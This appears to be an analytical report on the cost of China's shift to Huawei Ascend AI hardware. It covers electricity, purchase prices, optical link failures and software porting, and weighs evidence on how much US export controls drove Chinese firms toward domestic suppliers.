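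Huawei has shown that training on this scale is possible. It reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their theoretical speed. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B on H100s. Some of the difference comes from Pangu's mixture-of-experts design, which needs more communication between chips than Llama's simpler design. At 30%, Huawei needed about a third more chips than it would have at 40%.

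Customers have been slower to train on Ascends, and DeepSeek is the clearest example. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia (translated in Сизов, 2026, *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*). Unnamed people who know of the plan told Bloomberg that DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models and did not currently plan to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training. DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but kept relying on Nvidia's. DeepSeek did not comment.

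DeepSeek's choice suits the chips' strengths. In 8-bit arithmetic, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs are equivalent to about 9,000 Rubins, but in memory bandwidth they are equivalent to 29,000. Serving also lets the operator divide the cluster into many independent groups, so a fault in one need not stop the others. Software may be another obstacle to training on Ascends, since a mistake can spoil weeks of work.

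### The chips that a large cluster uses up

Using more chips to make up for weaker ones only works if a country can make enough of them. Eric Xu also announced a cluster of 64 full-size Atlas 950s, due at the end of 2026, with more than 520,000 accelerators and 524,000 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision. About 440 Nvidia Vera Rubin racks, with fewer than 32,000 accelerators, would match that speed. According to the Bloomberg report, shortages of parts such as high-end memory limit Huawei to hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026. One such cluster could require most of a year's production or even exceed it.

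Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek's order of 160,000 accelerators might take over a year to deliver, because Huawei also has to supply other customers and wants to export a few chips. The order would provide only part of the computing power for DeepSeek's data centre, which has a planned capacity of about a gigawatt (快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群*, 2026). According to CBINEWS, DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end computing limits the service it can offer on its V4-Pro model, and that it expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in volume.

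Other Chinese companies are building very large systems. In July 2026 Sugon showed its Dawning 8000 at a conference in Shanghai, and China Daily described it as China's first domestically produced AI cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Sugon's supernodes hold 640 accelerators each, so a cluster of that size built from them would have about 156 separate supernodes joined by a scale-out network. China Daily gives neither the speed of the chips nor the results of any training run, so its report is stronger evidence of Sugon's ambition than of the system's performance. At the same conference, a manager at the chip designer Moore Threads said that computing power was in short supply.

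American companies can build large clusters too, and with faster chips. Huawei's larger supernode gave it an advantage in 2025 partly because Nvidia had chosen to limit its own to one rack. Nvidia planned to connect more accelerators in its 2027 system, although Huawei's Eric Xu expected the full-size Atlas 950 to stay ahead of that system too.

Epoch AI, an American research group, argued in 2026 that Huawei's planned chips would not close the performance gap, and that making more memory in China would not be enough to close the gap in the number of chips. Huawei's main hope for a faster chip is LogicFolding, a way of stacking processor circuits. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with this technique in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to sell a stacked chip made with a far more advanced process. The next Ascend, the 960DT, will have 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s (ServerNews'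 *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти*, 2026). Its bandwidth will be 2.4 times that of the 950DT, but less than half that of the Rubin chips Nvidia introduced in 2026.

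## What the domestic route costs

Using more chips to make up for weaker ones raises hardware and electricity costs. Chinese companies mostly cannot buy Nvidia's latest racks, but comparing their systems with those racks gives an idea of the extra cost.

### Electricity

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for 1.67 times the computing, or about 2.5 times the power per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same analysts' figures in kilowatts, 559 for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's, which produce slightly lower ratios of 3.9 in total and 2.3 per operation. The optical links account for little of the gap. If each linear module draws 5 watts, all 6,912 draw about 35 kilowatts, or 6% of the Huawei system's total. Most of the rest goes to chips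 that do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's.

At full power all year, CloudMatrix384 uses

559 kilowatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.9 million kilowatt-hours.

The price of that electricity depends on the province. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting bills by up to half for large data centres that run on domestic chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the discount brings the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and additional cash grants could cover about a year's running costs. If 0.4 yuan is half the normal price, a CloudMatrix384 costs 3.9 million yuan (about $585,000) a year to power without the discount and just under 2 million yuan (about $290,000) with it, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

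Electricity for Huawei's system costs about 13,100 yuan a year per petaflop of 16-bit speed at the full price, and 6,500 yuan at half price. Nvidia's 2025 rack would cost 5,600 yuan per petaflop at the full price. The discount therefore removes nearly all of Huawei's disadvantage in electricity costs relative to that rack.

The provinces probably had a weaker chip in mind. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency* quotes the Financial Times as saying that Chinese chips are 30 to 50% less efficient than Nvidia's H20. At the worst end of that range, a chip needs twice the electricity to do the same work, which a half-price tariff exactly offsets. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) notes that the subsidies followed complaints from several technology groups about the running costs of domestic chips.

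The gap in power use has since grown. Huawei lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs, which reaches 58.8 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.7 kilowatts per petaflop. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is rated at 220 kilowatts for about 1,200 petaflops, or 0.18 kilowatts per petaflop. Huawei's newest system needs about nine times as much power per 8-bit operation, compared with 2.4 times in 2025. Per unit of memory bandwidth, its system needs only about 2.8 times as much. Both companies' 2026 power figures are ratings rather than measurements, and Huawei's seems to leave out the separate switch cabinets.

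### Where the purchase price goes

A CloudMatrix384 reportedly costs about $8 million, almost three times as much as a GB200 NVL72, according to Wccftech's *Huawei showcases its NVIDIA GB200 equivalent CloudMatrix AI cluster*. An Ascend 910C accelerator sold for about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At that price, the system's 384 accelerators would have cost $5.2 million, or 65% of the total.

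The remaining $2.8 million has to cover the network, 192 central processors and their memory, the power and cooling equipment, and Huawei's profit. Huawei does not publish what it pays for optical modules. Each $100 in a module's price adds about $690,000 to the system's cost, so at an assumed $200 each, the modules would account for 17% of the purchase price. If each of the 448 switch chips costs $1,000, including its share of the surrounding hardware, switching would add another 6%.

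For comparison, analysts at the research firm Bernstein estimate that all the networking in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack costs $1.27 million, or 14% of the rack's total cost, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Cables account for about $240,000 of that. Huawei probably spends a larger share on networking because its scale-up links are optical, while Nvidia's are copper.

Substrates and boards add much less to the cost. If a substrate panel for Huawei cost three times Leading Interconnect's average of about 7,800 yuan, and the factory scrapped half of the 36 substrates on it, each good substrate would cost about 1,300 yuan, roughly 1% of the price of a 910C. Circuit boards are larger but fewer, and even a sharp rise in laminate prices would add little to the price of a supernode.

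Low die yields do surprisingly little to the price as well. SMIC's yields on large dies are poor, though nobody outside the company seems to know exactly how poor. Assume that a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 80 Ascend dies:

| Share of dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Cost of the two dies in a 910C | 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | about $310 | 32 |
| 40% | 32 | $625 | 16 |
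| 20% | 16 | $1,250 | 8 |

A fall in yield from 80% to 20% adds about $940 to the cost of an accelerator that now sells for more than $16,000, but it cuts the number of accelerators produced by three-quarters. Poor yields therefore reduce China's chip supply more than they raise its costs. Patel and colleagues add that SMIC gave Ascend dies only a small part of its capacity because smaller phone chips made better business sense, so each wafer used for Ascends also means lost phone-chip sales.

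Memory adds far more to the cost than bad yields do. Since the US restricted HBM, Chinese chipmakers have bought much of theirs on the grey market at several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to people in the trade who spoke to Reuters. Bernstein puts the current price of HBM4 at $16.60 per gigabyte. At that price, the 128 gigabytes in a 910C would cost about $2,100, and at three times that price, about $6,400. This is only a rough guide because the 910C uses an older kind of HBM, but the extra $4,300 is more than four times the added cost of bad yields.

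Shortages pushed prices up quickly during 2026. The 910C rose to more than 110,000 yuan by September, an increase that adds over $1.1 million to the cost of a supernode without improving its performance. The 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, had raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

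### What is cheaper at home

Optical modules, circuit boards, connectors and copper cables are the parts most likely to save a Chinese builder money. Chinese companies sell the first two in large quantities to foreign customers who could buy elsewhere, so their prices must be competitive even after shipping and tariffs, which a buyer in China avoids. Linear optical modules are cheaper still because they leave out the American signal processor.

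Manufacturers' owners may have funded part of any saving on substrates made in China. Leading Interconnect sold below cost in 2023 and 2024 but is unlikely to continue now that demand exceeds supply.

Designing its own switch chips could either save Huawei money or cost it more. It pays no supplier's margin, but it spreads the design cost over far fewer chips than Broadcom does and needs many more of them per system. The accelerator dies and HBM almost certainly cost more than they would on the open market. Since they account for most of an accelerator's cost, and accelerators account for most of a supernode's, cheaper boards and modules cannot offset the extra expense.

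### A yearly account

A fair comparison must include both the purchase price and the cost of electricity. The table assumes that each system runs at full power for six years and that electricity costs 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The GB200 rack's price of $2.8 million is derived from the reported ratio of almost three, and the Vera Rubin rack's price of $9.1 million is Bernstein's estimate. Huawei has not published a price for the 1,024-accelerator Atlas 950. The accelerators alone would cost $38 million at 250,000 yuan each, and if they again make up 65% of the total, the whole system would cost about $59 million.

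| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Atlas 950 (1,024) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price ($ million) | 8.0 | 2.8 | 59 | 9.1 |
| One-sixth of the price ($ million) | 1.33 | 0.47 | 9.8 | 1.52 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 1,600 | 220 |
| Electricity per year ($ million) | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 0.23 |
| Yearly cost per 8-bit petaflop ($) | 3,300 | 1,700 | 12,200 | 1,460 |
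| The same with half-price electricity ($) | 2,800 | No discount | 11,400 | No discount |
| Yearly cost per TB/s of memory bandwidth ($) | 1,560 | 1,070 | 2,800 | 1,100 |

In 2025 a unit of computing cost nearly twice as much on Huawei's system as on Nvidia's, or 1.6 times as much with the electricity discount. In 2026 it costs about eight times as much, with or without the discount. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the ratio of Huawei's cost to Nvidia's rose from about 1.5 to 2.5.

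The Atlas 950 estimate is the least certain, because large customers probably negotiate lower prices and the card whose price was quoted may have more memory than the one on Huawei's website. But even if everything except the accelerators were free, the Atlas would cost almost six times as much per 8-bit operation as the Vera Rubin rack. Buyers of the 950DT are also paying for faster links and 4-bit arithmetic, which this measure leaves out.

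Nvidia's prices are uncertain too. MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*, cites analysts' estimates of $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack and about $4 million for a rack with Blackwell Ultra, the chip between Blackwell and Rubin. If a GB200 rack also cost $4 million, Huawei's 2025 penalty would shrink from over 90% to about 45%. Memory prices are a problem for Nvidia as well, and it is reportedly reducing the memory in the Rubin rack to save money, according to TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026).

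Electricity makes up 30% of CloudMatrix384's yearly cost but only about 15% of the Atlas 950's, because the accelerators have become so expensive. Halving the electricity price would cut an Atlas owner's yearly cost by 7%.

### Floor space and cooling

CloudMatrix384 fills 16 racks while Nvidia's system fills one, so each Huawei rack delivers about a tenth as much 8-bit arithmetic. In the full-size Atlas 950, a fifth of the cabinets would hold only communication equipment, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. At an assumed 10,000 yuan per square metre, the system's 1,000 square metres of floor space would cost 10 million yuan, compared with over 2 billion yuan for its accelerators at the quoted price. The weight is harder to accommodate than the area. Each compute cabinet puts 1,700 kilograms on 0.84 square metres, so some older buildings would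 need stronger floors.

Power supply and cooling are the expensive part of a data centre building. Bernstein estimates that the buildings, land, electrical equipment and cooling for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $15 billion, and assumes that the racks use 78% of the electricity. On those figures, the building and its equipment cost $10.8 million for each CloudMatrix384, more than the system itself, and $2.8 million for each NVL72. Construction costs much less in China, but even a third of Bernstein's figure would add $3.6 million to each CloudMatrix384. That cost would be spread over perhaps 15 or 20 years, and a discount on electricity would not reduce it.

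### Failures among thousands of optical links

An optical link fails when its module breaks for good or when the link "flaps", meaning it drops out and comes back, often within seconds. Dust drifting through the light's path in a plug-in module is enough to cause a flap.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an industry projection that a cluster with ten million optical modules would have a flap roughly every 48 seconds. For a single module, that means one flap every

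10,000,000 × 48 seconds ≈ 133,000 hours, or about 15 years.

With 6,912 modules, a CloudMatrix384 would have one every

133,000 ÷ 6,912 ≈ 19 hours.

Across the 61 supernodes that could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, some link would flap every 19 minutes. If each flap stopped the job for ten minutes, training would lose about a third of its time. Permanent failures are rarer, and replacing the failed modules costs much less than leaving accelerators idle. If a module lasts 2 million hours on average, about 30 fail per supernode each year, and replacing them at $200 each costs $6,000.

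Designers therefore try to keep a job running when a link drops. Huawei lists three such measures for the Atlas 950:

- With retransmission, the sender keeps a copy of the data until the receiver confirms it, and sends it again if it arrives damaged or not at all.
- A link with several lanes can lose one and carry on more slowly.
- Links between cabinets have what Huawei calls "2+2" protection, presumably two spare optical paths for two working ones.

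Spare paths work well if faults are independent, since two paths will almost never fail together by chance, but they help less if the paths share a part. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), about a network design that OpenAI has used to train its recent models, describes a faulty transceiver that interrupted four links in quick succession, three of them to machines in an active training job. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered fully, because the machines had other routes. But if the transceiver on a machine's own network card flaps, the card loses all its routes at once and the job cannot continue.

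How quickly traffic switches to another path matters a great deal. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports simulations of a very large cluster, in which Nvidia assumed an unusually high rate of flaps. Communication took 53% longer if network cards needed 100 milliseconds to adjust to a failed link, and 260% longer if they needed 300. Huawei says that its newer links switch within about 100 nanoseconds, a million times faster than the 100-millisecond case. If that holds in practice, flaps should barely slow its customers' clusters.

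Putting the optics next to the chip may also reduce link failures. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) cites results from Meta in which links with optics inside the chip package ran about five times as long between failures as links with plug-in modules. But technicians cannot replace optics built into a package, while they can swap a plug-in module in minutes. Huawei's near-packaged optics for the Ascend 960, described by TechNode, sit beside the chip, so they may be easier to replace than optics inside the package.

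*SHIFT* (2025) reports that Alibaba attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optics and 9.1% to network cards. The share caused by optics could be higher in Huawei's supernodes, since they have 18 optical modules per accelerator. A personal blog, *NPU CANN* (2026), relays a claim from a Huawei presentation that the Atlas 950 can run for 30 hours without interruption. Meta's Llama cluster, with about twice as many accelerators as a full-size Atlas, had an interruption every three hours. Thirty hours would be a good result, but the figure is a secondhand report of the seller's own claim, and no failure log supports it.

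### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, turns a program into instructions for Ascend chips. A model written in a common framework such as PyTorch usually needs few changes, because Huawei supplies an adapter. Code that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips is harder to move. They have to rewrite it for cores that work differently, check that the results still agree, and then find out why it runs slowly.

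The engineers' pay is a fixed cost, so it hurts small buyers most. Suppose the work takes ten engineers six months, and each costs a million yuan a year. The total of 5 million yuan is 12% of the price of the accelerators in one CloudMatrix384, at 110,000 yuan each. It is only about 0.01% of the price of DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which is about 40 billion yuan at the quoted price. DeepSeek would certainly employ more than ten people on this, but their pay would still be small compared with the price of the hardware.

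Slow or late software costs more. If an $8 million supernode with a six-year life sits idle for those six months, its owner loses about $670,000 of its value. Once it is running, slow software can nearly double the cost of each answer, as Huawei's standard library did in the StrataCL tests.

Few developers have said publicly how much time they lost. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, but did not say by how long. They also reported that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. They argue for tighter export controls, but their account is consistent with DeepSeek's later decision to use Huawei's Ascend chips only for running models.

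Rents are a broader but cruder measure of how much customers value the two kinds of chip. In August 2026 an H200 server, presumably with the usual eight accelerators, rented for 140,000 yuan a month in China, according to SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026). A server with eight Ascend 910B2s, an older Huawei chip, rented for between 13,500 and about 22,000 yuan in July (SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026)). The H200 is only about two and a half times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so customers were paying roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much for the same theoretical speed. The H200's larger and faster memory explains part of the difference, and its greater ease of use probably explains the rest.

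### A lasting penalty or a bearable one

Nvidia's pace of improvement is one argument that the penalty will last. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements, in which the Vera Rubin rack did up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous rack when running AI agents. This is a best case chosen by the seller. Rated 8-bit speed per kilowatt only slightly more than doubled between the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks, so most of the gain must come from software, the handling of long prompts and the choice of test. Huawei's newer Atlas 950, however, has a lower rated speed per kilowatt than its CloudMatrix384.

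The argument that China can bear the cost starts with its electricity supply. Patel and colleagues write that since about 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid, and that it is short of silicon, not power. The sums involved support this argument. If Huawei makes the 750,000 accelerators it reportedly plans for 2026, and each draws as much power as a 950DT, including its share of the cabinet's consumption, they would need about 1.2 gigawatts, costing about 8 billion yuan a year. Halving the tariff for all of them would cost the provinces about 4 billion yuan ($600 million) a year. By comparison, Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

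Subsidising hardware would be expensive. Even at the price of the older 910C, 750,000 accelerators cost more than 80 billion yuan. The state would have to pay nearly nine-tenths of the yearly cost of an Atlas 950 to make it match a Vera Rubin rack's for the same 8-bit speed. Subsidies on that scale seem unlikely, and so far Huawei has been able to raise its prices without them because its customers have few alternatives. Beijing may not mind very much, since most of what those customers overpay goes to Chinese companies, though some goes to grey-market memory dealers.

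## How much of the shift the controls caused

US export controls are probably the main reason Chinese companies buy domestic accelerators, even though these cost several times as much for the same computing power. This means they are probably also the main reason for the shift to the domestic packaging and scale-up links that come with those accelerators. The controls had much less to do with the growth of China's circuit-board and transceiver makers, which earn most of their AI revenue from foreign customers.

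Chinese industrial policy, Beijing's orders to avoid foreign chips, and the worldwide boom in AI spending also contributed to the shift in the same years. Each should produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Cause | When the shift should speed up | Who should be buying | Which parts should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls | After a listing or a new rule | Chinese customers, listed ones first | Controlled parts, and parts that buyers get with them |
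| Chinese industrial policy | Steadily from 2014 or 2015 | Chinese customers | Everything Beijing considers strategic, controlled or not |
| Beijing's orders | After each order, mainly since 2024 | State-owned and state-funded buyers first | The parts the order covers, even if they are still on sale |
| Worldwide AI boom | From 2023 | Nvidia and foreign cloud companies | Parts China already made well should sell in larger numbers |

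### Plans older than the controls

The controls cannot have created Beijing's ambitions for its chip industry, which predate them. China's State Council published its plan for the industry in June 2014. Made in China 2025, a broader plan for advanced manufacturing, followed in May 2015, four years before BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the state's Big Fund was already paying out money in 2015.

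The controls may have increased the amount of state funding. The first Big Fund had about 139 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, about 204 billion. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion, or $47.5 billion according to the newsletter AI Central. Beijing would probably have launched a third fund around then anyway, since the first two were five years apart, but it made this one about as large as the other two combined. *Export Controls Backfire*, in The Cipher Brief, cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of over $150 billion in state support from 2014 to 2030, so some of that money is still to come.

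### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

Chinese officials have also directly told companies not to buy certain foreign chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

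The H200 is the clearest case for separating the effect of Beijing's limits from that of Washington's. BIS has been willing to license the chip since January 2026, but no sales to Chinese companies had followed by mid-May because Beijing objected. The companies still wanted Nvidia chips, since H200 servers in China rented for far more than Huawei ones in August, even after adjusting for the H200's higher speed. Beijing was therefore the immediate obstacle to H200 sales in 2026, while Washington was still the obstacle to sales of Nvidia's faster Blackwell and Rubin chips.

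Beijing's refusal may be partly an effect of the controls, since Brookings attributes it to officials' fear of another cut-off. How much of the shift the controls caused therefore depends on what they are compared with. If Washington had never restricted chips, Chinese cloud companies would probably have kept buying Nvidia's best products, and Beijing would have had more trouble persuading them to stop. Lifting every restriction now would change much less, because Beijing's limits would remain and companies have already moved some of their software to Huawei's chips.

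### Timing

Beijing had been subsidising chips for years before most Chinese buyers switched to domestic suppliers. Chinese makers of chipmaking machines, for example, more than doubled their share of the home market after the controls tightened. This timing suggests that the controls were a cause of the shift, though not the only one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the machines for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, which may explain some of the recent increase.

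The order in which companies moved is stronger evidence of the controls' effect. Huawei started work on its UnifiedBus interconnect in 2019, the year BIS put it on the Entity List. Alibaba kept buying Nvidia systems for years after that and started its own protocol in 2024. The listing explains this five-year gap, which a national plan that applied to both companies does not.

Older kinds of chip show that Chinese policy can expand domestic production with little help from the controls. US rules mostly don't restrict these chips, yet Chinese capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total, according to CSIS. Of the three motives CSIS gives for buying them from Chinese factories, only fear of future controls depends on US policy. The other two are pressure from the Chinese government and the fact that the chips have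 become competitive.

### Who pays the suppliers

Even if the controls had caused every Chinese order that Innolight and Eoptolink received in 2025, they would explain less than a tenth of the two transceiver makers' revenue. Huawei's supernodes use a great many modules, but the world market is much larger. The 1,000 or more that Huawei has installed contain about

1,000 × 6,912 ≈ 6.9 million modules,

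roughly a third of what makers worldwide shipped in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

The controls may not have brought Chinese circuit board makers much extra work, even at home. Victory Giant and WUS depend mainly on foreign buyers. Without the controls, Chinese cloud companies would have bought more Nvidia servers, and Victory Giant makes boards for Nvidia, so a Chinese factory could have supplied the boards either way.

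CSIS describes a similar case in electric cars, where Tesla helped make China's supply chain much larger and more advanced. Those suppliers now also sell to Tesla's competitors. Nvidia's orders seem to have done much the same for Chinese board makers, without pressure from a cut-off.

Some other suppliers do depend on Chinese demand. SJ Semiconductor sells mostly to one customer, probably Huawei, and the substrate maker Leading Interconnect now gets more than half of its revenue from mainland China. These sales are evidence against the foreign AI boom as the main cause, but they do not show how much of the shift was due to the controls rather than to Beijing's orders or China's own demand for AI. SJ Semiconductor's sales are the stronger evidence that the controls had an effect, because Huawei had lost its Taiwanese packager.

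### A test from 2007

China is strongest in parts that Washington never restricted, such as boards and transceivers, and weakest in processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. This pattern does not show that the controls hold Chinese suppliers back, because Washington restricts the things China cannot make. A fair test would compare similar products, only some of which were restricted.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines an older export control. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting 77 categories of goods if they were for military use in China. It dropped 18 after public comments and restricted the other 59 in June 2007. Using data from 2000 to 2013, the paper compares Chinese companies that had imported restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change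 in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national plan or a boom in demand.

The affected companies imported 90% less of the restricted goods from the United States and 55% less from all countries combined. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patent applications in related fields.

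The 361% increase amounts to only 0.07 extra applications per supplier per year, from a base of about 0.02, so most suppliers still filed none. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from invoices dated 2014, so the sample may include companies that took up the business because of the rule. When they matched each importer with a very similar one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The two groups of goods also differed from the start, because BIS's decisions depended partly on whether China could buy a product elsewhere.

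Even with these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that a control can make Chinese companies work harder on the products it covers. The study does not show how often they succeeded, because many patents never lead to a product that sells.

### How listed companies changed suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) study the current generation of controls in a New York Fed paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on BIS lists and matched them to a database of supplier relationships that runs to the third quarter of 2023. They then compared listed companies with unlisted Chinese companies that also had American suppliers, from three years before each listing to three years after. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's coefficients, and each range covers two versions of the calculation.

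| Outcome for a listed Chinese company | Change relative to unlisted ones |
|---|---|
| American suppliers lost | 70 to 76% more |
| New Chinese suppliers | 49 to 60% more |
| Chinese share of all suppliers | up by about a third |
| American share of all suppliers | down by about a quarter |
| Total number of suppliers | No significant change |

The two groups had followed similar paths before the listings, which makes it less likely that the listed companies were already changing suppliers for some other reason. Listing therefore seems to cause a switch to Chinese suppliers. But the paper counts suppliers, not the value or quality of what they sell, so a new Chinese supplier of screws counts as much as one of switch chips. Its data also end before Huawei sold its first large supernodes.

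The controls also affected Chinese companies that BIS had not listed. After BIS listed one of an American supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier ended 50 to 75% more relationships with its other Chinese customers than similar exporters did. It also found fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues put that drop at 60 to 68% in their text, but their coefficients imply about 40%. They think the suppliers feared further controls or feared that the goods would reach a listed company. Chinese companies that can legally buy American connectors or switch chips therefore have a reason to look for another source, since the seller may stop supplying them.

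That source need not be Chinese. Crosignani and colleagues also found that companies in allied countries increased their revenue by 14 to 17% if they already supplied listed Chinese customers. Using monthly trade data, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that US restrictions raised exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore, in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre. In an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, 82% of companies with delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). These companies have an interest in saying so, and the figure does not separate Chinese suppliers from Japanese or European ones.

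### Research spending and patents

Studies disagree about how listing affects a company's own research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing raised neither research spending nor the share of revenue spent on research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, cite several other studies in which listed companies spent a larger share of revenue on research or filed more patents.

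Their own results suggest treating research intensity with caution. Albertson and colleagues, who work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, followed 149 listed companies between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33%, without a significant effect on solvency. Now take a company with revenue of 100 million yuan that spends 10 million on research. If its revenue falls by 58% and it changes nothing else, its research intensity rises from 10% to

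10 ÷ 42 ≈ 24%.

A higher ratio can therefore come from lost sales alone.

The MITRE study also shows that SJ Semiconductor's rapid growth after BIS listed it was unusual. Most of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list do not have Huawei as a likely customer. On average, listing seems to hurt the listed company and send some of its orders to other Chinese firms. The size of the damage is uncertain because only 149 of the companies had enough data, and the study could not detect whether some moved business to new, unlisted affiliates.

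The evidence from patents is also mixed. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that the US restricted with fields it did not. In the restricted fields, American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40%, while applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because they had less to gain from inventing for a shrinking American market. The drop in American patents may leave Chinese companies more room at home, but it is not evidence that they invented more.

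### A count of stock-market listings

*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, published by TechRadar in September 2026, seems to give a direct answer. The "report" in its headline is a Morgan Stanley count, cited by the South China Morning Post, covering 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 companies worked on a product for which China depends on foreign suppliers, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 companies working on such products, 19 were closely tied to the chip supply chain. Morgan Stanley put the share contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly at about 60%, up from 41%.

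The count shows that investors are putting more money into replacing foreign parts, but it does not show that the controls were responsible, because Chinese industrial policy has also been in effect every year since 2022. Chinese regulators, who decide which companies may list on the Star Market, reopened it in 2025 to technology companies that are not yet profitable. That decision alone could explain a higher share of such companies. A listing also does not mean that a company has removed a chokepoint. SJ Semiconductor, for example, went public in 2026 and is still short of core materials.

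### Biren, Iluvatar and Enflame in November 2026

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026, which tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories, gives a more immediate view of how companies react. Three makers of AI chips soon responded, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*:

- Biren said it had already replaced the relevant components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. It has its chips made and packaged in China.
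- Iluvatar CoreX said operations were normal and that it had close partnerships with several Chinese suppliers.
- Enflame said it had a healthy backlog of orders and was developing chips for cloud computing with a domestic supply chain.

All three were reassuring investors, and only Biren said it had finished switching. The new rule cannot have caused a change that Biren had already made. An earlier control probably did, since BIS put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023. Iluvatar and Enflame did not say how much they still buy abroad.

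On 25 November, shares in the chip designers Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX fell to their lowest levels since the companies listed. An analyst told Yicai that even designers with plenty of orders might have to reconsider when they could get chips made, and how many.

Shares in SJ Semiconductor, the connector maker Huafeng and Circuit Fabology, which makes exposure machines for circuit boards, then rose by the daily limit of 20% on 30 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Washington does not generally restrict connectors or board-making machines, so investors seem to expect the controls on chips to bring orders to these suppliers too. The brokerage Orient Securities reported that leading Chinese model developers planned to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster because of the new limits on renting chips abroad.

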